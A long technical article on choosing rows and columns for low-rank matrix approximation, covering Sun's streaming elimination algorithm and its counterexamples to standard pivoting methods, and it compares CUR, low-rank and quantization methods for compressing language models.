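A matrix of the form aaᵀ has three independent entries, x², xy and y². Any four such matrices are therefore linearly dependent, and this is what makes it possible to remove a row:

1. Take four rows and find numbers γ₁, …, γ₄, not all zero, for which γ₁a₁a₁ᵀ + … + γ₄a₄a₄ᵀ = 0.
2. If the γ's add up to more than zero, reverse all their signs. Their sum is now zero or negative, so at least one of them is negative.
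3. Add θγᵣ to each of the four weights, raising θ from zero until the first weight reaches zero.
4. Delete every row whose weight is now zero.

The changes cancel in the weighted sum, so it is still the identity, and the total weight has not grown. With their new weights, the remaining rows therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions. Whether a pair is suitable depends only on its two rescaled rows, which have not changed. So a pair that is suitable after the deletion was also suitable in the original matrix.

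A simple example is the matrix with rows (½, 0), (√½, 0), (√⅛, √½) and (−√⅛, √½), which also illustrated the short-row case of the earlier proof. With weights of 1/4, every rescaled row is twice the original row. The first two are (1, 0) and (√2, 0), so a₂a₂ᵀ is twice a₁a₁ᵀ. Adding 1/8 to row 2's weight therefore makes up for removing all of row 1's weight of 1/4, and the total weight falls from 1 to 7/8.

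### The last three rows

Repeating this step leaves two or three rows. If two remain, their rescaled block automatically satisfies the inequality. If three remain, let U now be the matrix with rows √wᵣ aᵣ, using the final weights, and let v be a unit vector perpendicular to both of its columns. The row to leave out is the one with the largest vᵣ²/(1 − wᵣ). With equal weights, this is the row where v has its largest entry in absolute value, as in Sengupta and Pautov's three-row case.

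To see why the rule works, number the rows so that row 3 is the one left out.

1. For any vector x, let z = Ux. U preserves length, so the squared length of x is z₁² + z₂² + z₃². The rescaled block turns x into a vector of squared length z₁²/w₁ + z₂²/w₂. It therefore doesn't shorten x if z₃² ≤ S, where S = z₁²(1 − w₁)/w₁ + z₂²(1 − w₂)/w₂.
2. Since v is at right angles to z, v₃z₃ = −(v₁z₁ + v₂z₂). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives v₃²z₃² ≤ (w₁v₁²/(1 − w₁) + w₂v₂²/(1 − w₂)) · S.
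3. Because row 3 has the largest ratio, the factor in front of S is at most (w₁ + w₂)v₃²/(1 − w₃). The weights add up to at most 1, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ 1 − w₃, and the factor is at most v₃².
4. v₃ is not zero, so dividing by v₃² gives z₃² ≤ S.

Step 3 loses nothing only if the weights add up to 1 and the three ratios are equal, which means vᵣ² = (1 − wᵣ)/2. The matrices that attain the √n bound meet these conditions. Their rows form Nesterenko's three groups, and merging each group of p identical rows into one row of weight p/n gives a three-row problem in which all three ratios are equal.

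### Reading the rows once

The elimination step involves only four rows at a time, so a program can apply it while it is still reading the matrix. With equal weights, Sun's algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Read the next row of U and skip it if it is zero. Otherwise, multiply it by √n and add it to the list with weight 1/n.
3. If the list now contains four rows, carry out the elimination step, which removes at least one of them.
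4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are no more rows.
5. Compute the norm of the inverse for every pair left in the list, at most three pairs, and return the pair with the smallest.

After r rows, the weighted sum of aaᵀ over the list equals the sum of uuᵀ over the rows read so far, and the total weight is at most r/n. After the last row, the weighted sum is the identity and the total weight is at most 1, so the theorem guarantees a suitable pair among the rows left in the list.

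The number of operations is proportional to n, and memory use does not grow with n. For a million rows, the program performs fewer than a million eliminations, while an exhaustive search would check about 500 billion pairs.

According to the survey *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026), Osinsky's method already matches the maximum-volume guarantee in a number of operations proportional to nk², which for two columns is proportional to n. Sun's algorithm achieves the smaller bound √n at a comparable speed.

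The time this saves depends on the shape of the original table. Before selecting rows, a program usually has to compute the first two singular vectors by multiplying by the table several times. For a square n × n table, each multiplication takes n² steps and checking every pair of rows takes a few times n², so the faster selection makes little difference to the total. It matters for tables with far more rows than columns, where the number of pairs can greatly exceed the number of entries.

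The algorithm always returns a pair that satisfies the bound, but not always the best pair. For example, with six rows of equal length, 30 degrees apart, the γ's always add up to zero, so step 2 of the elimination allows either sign. One series of choices ends with two perpendicular rows, whose inverse has norm √3. Another ends with three rows 60 degrees apart, and the inverse for any two of them has norm √6, exactly the bound. An exhaustive search would always find a perpendicular pair.

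### Formulas for the computer

Two parts of the algorithm need a formula. The first is finding the γ's. For rescaled rows a_p and a_q, let

d_pq = a_p1 a_q2 − a_p2 a_q1,

which is, up to sign, the area of the parallelogram they span. If no two of the four rows are parallel, one solution is

γ = (d₂₃d₂₄d₃₄, −d₁₃d₁₄d₃₄, d₁₂d₁₄d₂₄, −d₁₂d₁₃d₂₃).

This comes from Cramer's rule, which expresses each γ as a 3 × 3 determinant up to sign. Each determinant is a product of three of the areas. If rows p and q are parallel, a simpler solution is γ_p = 1/|a_p|² and γ_q = −1/|a_q|², with the other two equal to zero.

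For the rescaled rows (√2, 0), (1, 1), (0, √2) and (−1, 1), which have equal lengths and are each 45 degrees from the next, the formula gives γ = (4, −4, 4, −4). If all the weights start at 1/4, those of rows 2 and 4 reach zero together, leaving rows 1 and 3, which are perpendicular.

The formula is mathematically exact, but computing it can be unreliable. Each term is a product of three areas, so it grows with the sixth power of the rows' lengths. Very long or very short rows can produce numbers too large or too small to store. A small area is also ambiguous, since the two rows may be nearly parallel or just short.

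Sun avoids both problems by first scaling the four vectors to length 1. Each d_pq is then the sine of the angle between two rows, and dividing the resulting γ's by the squared lengths |a_q|² corrects for the scaling. If a sine is at most about four times the computer's relative rounding error, the program treats those two rows as parallel.

The other formula is for the norm of the inverse at the end. For a block B with rows (b₁₁, b₁₂) and (b₂₁, b₂₂), let

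- s = √((b₁₁ + b₂₂)² + (b₁₂ − b₂₁)²)
- t = √((b₁₁ − b₂₂)² + (b₁₂ + b₂₁)²)

Then ‖B⁻¹‖ = (s + t) / (2|det B|), because s and t are the sum and difference of the two singular values, in one order or the other. Half of s + t is therefore the larger singular value, and dividing |det B| by it gives the smaller. A program could also get the smaller one by halving the difference between s and t, but when s and t are nearly equal, the subtraction loses most of the correct digits.

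### Matrices on which the standard methods fail

Sun constructs a single family of matrices on which five standard methods all do worse than √n: exact maximum volume, local volume swaps, column-pivoted QR, Bischof–Stewart pivoting and LU with partial pivoting.

The starting point is again a matrix with three groups of rows that attains the bound. Any two rows from different groups form a submatrix whose inverse has norm √n, but the volumes of these submatrices differ if the groups differ in size. For nine rows in groups of 1, 4 and 4, a pair containing the single row has volume 0.264, while a pair from the two larger groups has volume 0.167. Maximum-volume selection therefore picks a pair containing the single row, although the norm of the inverse is the same for both kinds of pair. Sun then adjusts the matrix so that the norm exceeds √n for pairs containing the single row, while those pairs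 still have the largest volume.

With nine rows, the adjusted matrix consists of

- (2/3, 0), once
- (√(5/72), √(1/8)), four times
- (√(5/72), −√(1/8)), four times

The squares in the first column add up to 4/9 + 8 · 5/72 = 1 and those in the second to 8 · 1/8 = 1. The products of the two columns cancel, so the columns are orthonormal. (Reversing the signs of some rows, as here, doesn't affect any of the norms.) The 36 pairs of rows are of three kinds:

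| Pair | How many | Volume | Singular values | Norm of the inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 and any other row | 8 | 0.236 | 0.731 and 0.322 | 3.10 |
| One row from each group of four | 16 | 0.186 | 0.500 and 0.373 | 2.68 |
| Two rows from the same group | 12 | 0 | 0.624 and 0 | No inverse |

The bound for nine rows is 3, so every pair containing row 1 fails. Such a pair has the largest volume only because its larger singular value is so large.

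All three pivoting rules choose row 1 first. Column-pivoted QR and Bischof–Stewart pivoting choose it because it is the longest row, and LU chooses it because it has the largest first entry. None of the three can undo this choice later. Local swaps that accept every increase in volume also bring in row 1, even when they start from a good pair.

Sun's algorithm merges identical rows as it reads them, leaving one row from each group, with weights 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. The three-row rule gives a ratio of 5/8 for row 1 and 2/5 for each of the others, so it leaves out row 1. The remaining pair has an inverse of norm 2.68, the smallest possible for this matrix.

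Sun gives formulas for every odd n from 9 upwards. The pair that the standard methods choose has

‖U_I⁻¹‖ = ½√(3n − 4 + √(5n² − 20n + 16)),

while the best pair has √(n(n − 1)/(2(n − 4))). (At n = 7, both formulas give √7, because the matrix is then one of those that attain the bound.) An extra row of zeros covers even n from 12 upwards.

| Rows n | Bound √n | Five standard methods | Sun's algorithm |
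|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 3.10 | 2.68 |
| 101 | 10.05 | 11.41 | 7.22 |
| 4,097 | 64.01 | 73.22 | 45.28 |

As n grows, the norm of the inverse approaches 1.144√n for the standard methods and 0.707√n for Sun's algorithm, a ratio of (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. With 4,097 rows, the pairs they choose differ by 62 percent in this norm but by less than 0.04 percent in volume, so volume is almost useless for telling them apart.

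These matrices are consistent with the earlier guarantees, since 1.144√n is well below the older bound of about 1.41√n. Even on matrices built to make them perform badly, the five methods choose pairs whose error factor is at most about 1.6 times the best pair's.

### The experiments

Sun also compared the methods on random variations of these matrices. Each test matrix began with three groups of rows, with random group sizes, directions, signs and order. Sun then added random noise to every entry, at about 2 percent of the typical entry size, and made the columns orthonormal again.

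Sun generated 2,000 such matrices at each of several sizes from 8 to 1,024 rows and recorded each method's worst result. For all five standard methods, that result exceeded √n at every size. Sun's algorithm stayed below √n on every matrix, and its worst results were close to those of an exhaustive search for the best pair.

The other experiment added noise to the 512-row counterexample, at levels from a thousandth of the typical entry to ten times that entry, again with 2,000 matrices at each level. With little noise, the median result of the standard methods stayed near 1.144√n. As the noise increased, exact maximum volume was the first of the five to fall below √n, probably because the good and bad pairs have nearly the same volume and a little noise can reverse their order. The pivoting rules choose the longest row first, and here that row is about 41 percent longer than the others, so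 it takes more noise to hide the difference.

Once the noise was about as large as the original entries, all the methods did much better than √n. A matrix with hundreds of random rows has many pairs that are long and nearly perpendicular, so any sensible rule, including the standard methods, finds one.

The first experiment records only the worst of 2,000 results, so we can't tell from it how often the standard methods exceed the bound. In both experiments, Sun measured only the norm of the inverse, not running time or the error in approximating a complete table. None of the test matrices came from a neural network.

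### The part played by Gemini

In a statement on the use of AI, Sun's paper describes the mathematical results as the product of interaction between Sun and Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) reports that the model became available to developers, scientists and consumers on 10 November. Sun had access through a Google program for scientists and used the model in Antigravity, which *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) describes as Google's AI coding platform.

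After the work on three columns produced the idea of eliminating rows, Sun directed the development of a short proof for two columns. Sun also asked whether the proof could become an algorithm and began searching for matrices on which the standard methods fail. Gemini helped program the experiments and prepare the figures. Sun wrote the paper, using Gemini and ChatGPT for language editing, and verified all the results. It is unclear from the statement who found each step of the proof or the formula for the counterexamples.

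The elimination step works for any number of columns. For k columns, aaᵀ has k(k + 1)/2 independent entries, so the step can remove rows until at most that many remain. With three columns, at most six rows remain, so proving the weighted statement for up to six rows would prove the conjecture for three columns and any number of rows. Conversely, the conjecture for three columns would imply the weighted statement, because repeating a row has the same effect as giving it more weight.

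But six rows are still too many for the rest of the proof. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument works for any k as long as only one row has to be removed, and with three columns, three of the six may have to be. With 128 columns, elimination can stop with as many as 8,256 rows left, so it might not remove any rows from a matrix with only 4,096.

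## Row-and-column approximation in neural networks

Researchers have already applied row and column selection to neural networks, using it to shrink the weight matrices of language models, reduce the data a model stores while generating text, and estimate large tables of scores for search. All the methods described here for these purposes predate the 2026 theorem.

### Replacing weight matrices

A language model predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word. Park and Moon (2025), in *CURing Large Models*, replaced some of the weight matrices in such models with selected rows and columns. Their main example is Llama 3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 32 layers and about 8 billion parameters. The method works as follows:

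1. Run 128 web texts through the model and measure the angle between the vector that enters each layer and the vector that leaves it. Layers with small angles change the data least, so the method compresses those first. It leaves the first and last layers alone.
2. In each chosen layer, compress three of the seven large weight matrices, known as query, key and gate.
3. Multiply the absolute value of each weight by the typical size of the input it receives. This gives a table S of importance scores.
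4. Compute the leading singular vectors of S and use DEIM, the pivoting rule that Sorensen and Embree also used, to choose the rows and columns.
5. Copy those rows and columns from the original weight matrix W and compute the middle matrix from all of W.

At the maximum rank of 256, a 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix shrinks from 16.8 million numbers to 2.2 million. Compressing ten layers shrinks the whole model by only 9 percent, from 8.03 to 7.32 billion parameters, because most of its matrices stay the same.

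Park and Moon measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. They also used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each.

| Test | Original | Ten layers compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on C4 (web pages) | 23.79 | 77.33 |
| Perplexity on WikiText2 (Wikipedia) | 566.21 | 705.40 |
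| BoolQ, correct answers | 82.1% | 75.8% |
| MMLU, correct answers | 67.3% | 64.9% |

Perplexity on web pages more than triples, while the MMLU score falls by only 2.4 points. A model can still pick the right answer from a short list after it has become much worse at predicting text, so multiple-choice scores alone can make compression look harmless.

Further training can repair some of the damage. Park and Moon trained only the middle matrices, on 32,000 web texts, to imitate the original layers. Perplexity then fell to 17.56 on C4 and 97.95 on WikiText2, both better than the original model's scores. A compressed imitation is unlikely to understand language better than the model it imitates. The test conditions probably explain part of the improvement, since Park and Moon cut all texts to 128 tokens. Their WikiText2 figure for the original model, 566, is also far above the 6.24 that Shao,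 Zhang and colleagues (2026) report for Llama 3.1-8B in *LowRankArena*.

Theory guarantees little about the method's accuracy at this rank, so the case for it rests on measurements. Park and Moon quote Sorensen and Embree's error bound, but the known worst-case limit on each of its two factors under DEIM contains 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. That limit also assumes that the rows and columns are chosen using the singular vectors of W, while this method uses those of S.

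Compressing ten layers took 129 seconds on one graphics processor, while an earlier method called SliceGPT needed about 44 minutes for a slightly smaller model. These times measure the compression, not how fast the compressed model runs.

Another reason to prefer original columns to singular vectors is that researchers may be able to reuse what they have already learned about what parts of a network do. Park and Moon found that the activity in the selected columns closely matched that in the original model.

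Results for methods based on the singular value decomposition give some idea of how much performance drops when low-rank approximation is applied more widely. Shao and colleagues tested five such methods under identical conditions. With 80 percent of the parameters kept in the compressed layers of Llama 3.1-8B, the best method raised perplexity on C4 from 9.10 to 17.68, and average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests fell from 71.6 to 59.0 percent. With 60 percent kept, its perplexity was 51.82, compared with 34.85 for a method that removes whole parts of the network instead. The ranking of the five methods also changed from one model to another.

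### Choosing which past tokens to keep

Language models also produce large matrices while they run. For every token, each attention head (a part of a layer that gathers information from earlier tokens) computes three short vectors called the query, key and value. The head compares the newest token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. It then averages the values using these weights to produce its output.

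The model stores old keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. The cache grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1-8B, a text of 128,000 tokens needs a 15.6 GB cache, about as much memory as the model's weights take at 16 bits each.

*Value-Guided KV Compression for LLMs via Approximated CUR Decomposition* (Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty, 2025) presents CurDKV, a method for shrinking the cache. (This Sengupta is Ayan Sengupta of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, not AIRI's Richik Sengupta.) The keys in a head form a matrix with one row per token, and the values form another. CurDKV keeps some rows and deletes the rest.

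Unlike a skeleton approximation, this method never rebuilds the missing rows. Rebuilding them at full rank would save no space. Each key in this model has 128 entries, so 128 suitable rows determine all the others, but the coefficients needed to rebuild a key would take up as much space as the key itself.

CurDKV's choice of rows is based on leverage scores. The leverage score of a row is the squared length of the matching row in the matrix of left singular vectors, the same quantity as |uᵢ|² in the proof for two columns. Computing the singular vectors would take too long, so CurDKV uses a shortcut:

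1. Multiply the keys and the values by a random matrix with 20 columns.
2. Take the squared length of each resulting row as its score.
3. Multiply each token's key score by its value score.
4. Keep the first four tokens, which tend to attract attention whatever they contain, and then those with the highest scores.

This shortcut estimates the squared length of each key or value rather than its leverage score, because multiplying by such a random matrix preserves the lengths of rows on average. The two quantities are proportional only when all the singular values are equal. *Compactor* (2025), a similar method, includes the missing step of computing the singular vectors of the smaller, randomly projected matrix, and takes the scores from those.

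Volume shows whether two chosen rows are nearly parallel, but neither kind of score does. This matters less for CurDKV because it doesn't invert a block of chosen rows, so keeping two similar tokens only wastes space.

Ayan Sengupta and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in the attention output. If V is the matrix of n values and V′ is V with the deleted rows set to zero, the error is at most √n‖V − V′‖ + 2√n‖V′‖ in the Frobenius norm. This sum is always at least √n‖V‖, which is the most the norm of the original output can be. The bound would hold even for a method that replaced the output with zeros, so it can't explain why CurDKV works.

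The experiments compare CurDKV with several other methods, including SnapKV, which keeps the tokens that have received the most attention. They use LongBench, a collection of 16 tasks on long texts, and the Ruler tasks, which ask for facts hidden in long passages. In both, the methods had to delete tokens before seeing the question.

| Test and model | Full cache | Deleted | CurDKV | SnapKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
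| LongBench, Llama 3.1-8B | 45.7 | 30% | 48.9 | 45.3 |
| | | 90% | 35.7 | 33.7 |
| LongBench, Mistral-7B | 43.3 | 30% | 45.6 | 42.1 |
| | | 90% | 29.1 | 32.6 |
| Ruler, Llama 3.1-8B | 99.6 | 30% | 98.7 | 80.4 |
| | | 90% | 34.7 | 22.0 |

It is odd that deleting 30 percent of the cache improves the LongBench score. Most of the gain for Llama comes from a single task, where the score rises from 29.5 to 67.0. Without that task, the average goes from 46.7 to 47.7. When CurDKV deletes 90 percent, it loses most of the hidden facts, as one would expect of a method that doesn't know what the question will be. (In their discussion, Ayan Sengupta and colleagues put CurDKV ahead of SnapKV on Mistral at 90 percent, but the scores in their table put it 3.5 points behind.)

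For a text of 128,000 tokens, deleting 80 percent of the cache reduces it to about 3 GB. Generating the answer then takes less than 6 seconds instead of 10. However, processing the text beforehand takes 14 to 15 seconds instead of 10 because CurDKV computes the scores, so the total time is about the same. The method saves time only if the answer is longer or if several questions use the same cache.

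### Estimating a table of scores

Search systems often need to score how well a query matches each of many items. A cross-encoder is a neural network that reads the query and one item together and returns a score. This is accurate but slow, because the network has to run once for every pair. Systems usually have a simpler method pick some candidates and run the cross-encoder only on those, but then the cross-encoder never scores good items that the simpler method missed.

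Yadav, Monath and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Search for Cross-Encoder Models using Matrix Factorization*, avoided the simpler method by treating the scores as a matrix, with a row for each query and a column for each item. The skeleton formula fits this problem well:

1. In advance, run the cross-encoder on a set of sample queries and every item. This fills in some complete rows.
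2. When a new query arrives, run the cross-encoder only on a small set of items, called anchors.
3. Estimate the query's scores for all the other items from the anchor scores and the stored rows.

With 10,000 items and 100 anchors, for example, the network runs 100 times for a new query instead of 10,000. The matrix of estimates has rank at most 100, and computing the estimates for each query takes about a million multiplications, which is very little compared with running a network.

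Skeleton approximation has its clearest advantage over the singular value decomposition in this application, because each missing score requires another run of the network. The entries of a weight matrix or a cache, by contrast, are already in memory. The choice of anchors matters for the same reason as the choice of rows and columns in any skeleton approximation.

But an approximation with a small error across the whole table can still put the best items in the wrong order, which matters in search because users see only the top results. In *Efficient k-NN Search with Cross-Encoders using Adaptive Multi-Round CUR Decomposition*, Yadav, Monath and colleagues (2023) identify this as a weakness of choosing the anchors only once. Their later method, ADACUR, estimates the scores, adds the items with the highest estimates to the anchors, and repeats this over several rounds. Its accuracy therefore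 improves most among the items closest to the query.

The streaming example in PAI's coverage of the AIRI result is the same kind of problem. But a search system can compute any missing score when it needs it, while a streaming service can't make a new customer watch and rate a particular set of films.

### Why fewer multiplications may not save time

A graphics processor's speed can be limited by its arithmetic or by how fast it fetches data from memory. When a language model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens at once. Each weight it fetches is used in many multiplications, so arithmetic is usually the limit. When the model writes, it produces one token at a time and fetches all its weights again for each one. If it serves only a few users at once, the processor spends most of its time waiting for data.

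A low-rank layer needs fewer multiplications. Shao and colleagues found that this mainly sped up processing prompts, particularly when the processor handled many at once, and that the speed-ups shrank when the task was mostly generating text.

Low rank also reduces the number of weights to fetch, but *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) gives several reasons why this may not speed up text generation. One large multiplication becomes two smaller ones, each with a fixed start-up time. The result of the first has to be stored before the second can use it, and small matrices may leave part of the processor idle. In one test, a compressed model did 58 percent fewer arithmetic operations but ran 35 percent slower than the original, which produced 2,448 tokens per second.

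Fixed start-up time limits the speedup, as a rough calculation shows. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at 16 bits per weight occupies about 34 MB, and a processor that fetches 2 TB per second needs about 17 microseconds to read it. The two factors of a rank-256 approximation occupy about 4 MB and take about 2 microseconds to read. Starting an operation on a graphics processor typically takes a few microseconds, which may now exceed the reading time, so reducing the rank further would make almost no difference to the total time.

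*Compression Trinity* (2026) describes the same effect for small low-rank matrices used alongside a larger weight matrix. Lowering their rank does not reduce their running time proportionally. To address this, the paper reduces the number of separate operations by attaching one of the small matrices to the large one and combining multiplication by the other with the addition that follows.

The speed-up also depends on the hardware. In *BALF* (2025), low-rank versions of ResNet-50, an image-classification network, showed no consistent speed-up on an A100, a data-center processor. *BALF* cites other work in which ResNet-50 with low-rank layers achieved nearly the full theoretical speed-up on specialized chips.

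Low rank can also help when a model doesn't fit in the graphics processor's memory. *FLRC* (2025) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about 8 GB of graphics memory. The weights that didn't fit stayed in the computer's main memory, and the system transferred them as needed. These transfers are so slow that moving fewer weights speeds up the whole process. This setup is closer to a personal device than a data center test is, and it is where the media's claims about offline assistants are most plausible. But for long texts, the key-value cache may need more memory than the weights do, and compressing the weights doesn't shrink the cache.

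### COMPOT

Two other Russian compression methods made the news later in 2026, and their developers had tested both on language models. In December, CNews (2026) reported in *МТС и ИТМО разработали способ уменьшить языковые нейросети без дообучения* that COMPOT, a method from the company MWS AI and ITMO University, reduces the memory a model needs with "minimal losses" in the accuracy of its answers.

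*COMPOT* (Makhov, Shopkhoev and colleagues, 2026) describes the full method, which loosens the main restriction of low-rank approximation. In a rank-k approximation, every column of the weight matrix is a combination of the same k vectors. COMPOT uses a larger set of vectors, called a dictionary, but each column uses only some of them, and the selection can differ between columns. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix compressed by 20 percent, the dictionary has about 2,100 vectors and each column uses about 1,050 of them. A low-rank approximation of the same size would have 1,638 vectors, shared by all columns.

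COMPOT tries to preserve what a layer does to typical inputs rather than the weights themselves. It runs 256 sample texts through the model and records the inputs X that reach each weight matrix W. It then looks for a replacement that changes the product XW as little as possible. After a change of coordinates that turns this into an ordinary approximation problem, it repeats two steps 20 times:

1. With the dictionary fixed, compute the coefficients of each column and keep only the largest ones.
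2. With the coefficients fixed, find the best dictionary whose vectors are orthonormal. A singular value decomposition gives the exact answer.

Neither step can increase the error. COMPOT also compresses some matrices more than others, depending on how quickly their singular values fall.

For Llama 3-8B, Makhov and colleagues report these results:

| Compression | Average accuracy on eight tests | Perplexity on WikiText |
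|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 7.3 |
| 20% | 65.3% | 12 |
| 30% | 60.9% | 17 |
| 40% | 51.7% | 43 |

COMPOT did better than the other factorization and pruning methods in this comparison, but a five-point loss for a 20 percent reduction is not minimal. Scores fell far more on difficult tasks. On a set of hard mathematics problems, another model, Qwen3-8B, dropped from 52.5 percent to 12.8 percent at 20 percent compression and to 2.5 percent at 30 percent.

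The description "without loss of quality" would be fair for the speech recognition results. Makhov and colleagues compressed part of Whisper Large V3, a model that transcribes speech. At 20 percent compression, its word error rate fell from 2.74 percent to 2.46 percent on clear recordings and was practically unchanged on more difficult ones.

In a separate speed test, COMPOT made Llama 3-8B produce 21 percent more tokens per second on average, with gains from 14 to 37 percent depending on the load. Makhov and colleagues compressed only two types of matrices, by 60 percent, and used software written for matrices with many zeros. This reduced the model's total size by about 28 percent. If fetching the weights took up all the running time, the speed gain would be about 39 percent, so the average gain was roughly half of what was possible. The accuracy results above come from other settings and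 don't show how well this faster version answers questions.

### HARP

HARP came out in May 2026 and reached the news in October. It is a form of quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits rather than reducing the number of weights. Models commonly use 16 bits per weight, and HARP reduces this to between 2 and 4.

Quantization works badly when a few numbers are much larger than the rest, because the small set of available values then has to cover a wide range. Rotating the coordinates can help. For example, rotating the vector (4, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (2.8, 2.8), which has the same length but a smaller maximum. Earlier methods rotate the weight matrices in a fixed, partly random way. *HARP* (Zagitov, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) instead uses sample texts to adjust the rotation to each layer. A full rotation matrix would be as large as the weight matrix, so *HARP* builds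 the rotation from several simple steps, each of which mixes small groups of coordinates, usually eight at a time.

The rotation itself is lossless. If a layer rotates its inputs to match and rotates its outputs back, it computes exactly the same function as before. All the loss comes from the rounding that follows. For Llama 2 7B, the perplexities were as follows:

| Bits per weight | WikiText2 | C4 |
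|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.12 | 6.63 |
| 4 | 5.22 | 6.78 |
| 3 | 5.51 | 7.19 |
| 2 | 7.23 | 9.49 |

At 4 bits, perplexity on WikiText2 rises by 2 percent, which many users would not notice. At 2 bits it rises by 41 percent, and the score on a set of difficult science questions falls from 40 to 33 percent. Larger models degrade less at 2 bits. Perplexity rises by 29 percent for the version with 70 billion parameters, but by 93 percent for a model with 1 billion, which is closer to the size that would fit on a phone.

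In its headline, CNews (2026), in *Ученые МФТИ научились «упаковывать» нейросети без потери качества*, announced compression "without loss of quality". The article under it is more careful. It reports that models run twice as fast and lose less information than with the standard approach. Both statements are correct, but they refer to different comparisons. On a consumer graphics card, the 2-bit version of Llama 2 7B produced 128 tokens per second, about twice as many as the 16-bit original's 61. The standard approach, with a fixed rotation, is faster still, at 142. HARP therefore gives up a tenth of the speed to recover some of the lost quality. Denis Gritsenko's *Izvestia* article of the same day, *Невыносимая легкость бита* (2026), mentions a small drop in accuracy in its summary, which is a better description. (CNews credits the work to the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology,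 while the paper lists MIRAI, BRAIn Lab and Innopolis University.)

Quantization, too, brings a smaller speedup in practice than its compression would suggest. The 2-bit weights take up about an eighth of the original space, but the model runs only 2.1 times as fast. At 4 bits it runs 1.5 times as fast. Still, the speedup appears when the model generates one token at a time, where low-rank methods perform poorly. Quantization can also make it possible to run a model that would otherwise be too large. Llama 2 13B did not fit in the card's 16 GB of memory at 16 bits, but at 2 bits it produced 84 tokens per second.

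### Low rank and quantization on the same model

Makhov et al. and Zagitov et al. both tested Llama 2 7B, but their results are only roughly comparable because the evaluation procedures differed. COMPOT's sample texts in this test also came from WikiText, which favours it on the WikiText measure.

| Method | Reduction in weight storage | Perplexity on WikiText2 | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
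| COMPOT | 20% | 6.22 | 9.34 |
| COMPOT | 40% | 8.91 | 20.40 |
| HARP, 2 bits | 87% | 7.85 | 9.68 |

The figures for HARP differ from those above because this test used shorter texts. On C4, removing a fifth of the storage with COMPOT does almost as much damage as removing seven-eighths with HARP. The comparison covers one model, but the difference is very large and suggests that low-rank methods are a poor first choice for shrinking a language model.

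They might still be useful in combination with quantization. Makhov and colleagues compressed the older Llama-7B to 2.8 GB in two ways. Quantization to 3 bits with GPTQ, a common method, gave a perplexity of 16.28 on WikiText2, while COMPOT followed by 4-bit quantization gave 9.62. How strongly this favors combining them depends on the quality of the quantization. HARP at 3 bits needs about 2.6 GB for Llama 2 7B, a model of nearly the same size, and raises its perplexity only from 5.12 to 5.51.

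## What the theorem guarantees for a trained network

The April 2026 theorem covers approximations built from two rows, columns or singular vectors of a weight matrix, whereas the compression methods described so far keep hundreds or thousands from each matrix. One example is a layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix A, the size of the query matrices in Llama 3.1-8B.

### Two rows out of 4,096

The 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers. A rank-2 approximation holds 2 · (4,096 + 4,096) = 16,384, or 1,024 times fewer. At 16 bits per number, storage falls from 34 MB to 33 KB.

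Let U be the 4,096 × 2 matrix of the first two left singular vectors of A. Sengupta and Pautov's theorem guarantees that U has two rows forming a block whose inverse has norm at most √4,096 = 64. If we keep the same two rows of A and rebuild the others from them, the error in spectral norm is therefore at most 64σ₃. The earlier maximum-volume guarantee was about 90.5σ₃. The truncated singular value decomposition takes up the same space and has an error of exactly σ₃.

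Replacing the whole matrix with zeros gives an error of σ₁, so the guarantee is informative only if its bound is smaller than σ₁, which requires σ₃ to be less than σ₁/64. The improvement from 90.5 to 64 turns an uninformative guarantee into an informative one only when σ₃ lies between σ₁/90.5 and σ₁/64. For a skeleton built from two rows and two columns with G⁻¹ in the middle, σ₃ would have to be below σ₁/4,096.

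A matrix's stable rank gives a quick test. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. If σ₃ is less than σ₁/64, the first two singular values contribute at most 2 to the stable rank and the other 4,094 contribute less than 4,094/4,096 in total, so the stable rank is below 3. A layer with a stable rank of 3 or more must therefore have a σ₃ of at least σ₁/64, and the theorem can't rule out an error as large as the one from deleting all its weights.

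### How slowly the singular values fall

Training usually starts from random weights, so a random matrix is a good baseline. The singular values of a large random matrix follow a known distribution, the Marchenko–Pastur law. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the largest singular values are nearly equal, the stable rank is about 1,024, and the first two singular values account for only 0.2 percent of the sum of squares. It takes about 51 percent of the singular values to reach 90 percent of that sum, and about 77 percent to reach 99 percent.

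In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared this law with the weights of three language models, including Llama 3.1-8B. In the query matrices, training had pushed some singular values well above the random range. In one Llama query matrix of the size considered here, a few singular values stood out, and their singular vectors lined up with directions in which the layer's inputs vary. The attention-output matrices, which combine the results of the attention heads, stayed close to the random curve. For a matrix like that, σ₃ is almost as large as σ₁, and the theorem's limit is about 64 times the norm of the matrix.

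Other measurements also show slow decay. *VeFA* (2025) reports that in three older and fairly small models, CLIP ViT-B/16, RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 Medium, it takes roughly the top two-thirds of the singular values to reach 99 percent of the sum of squares. That is only slightly more concentrated than random numbers. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) examined how training changed the weights of small networks. In its largest model, these changes needed 44 to 50 percent of full rank to reach 90 percent of the sum of squares, and 77 to 80 percent to reach 99 percent, which is practically the same as for random numbers.

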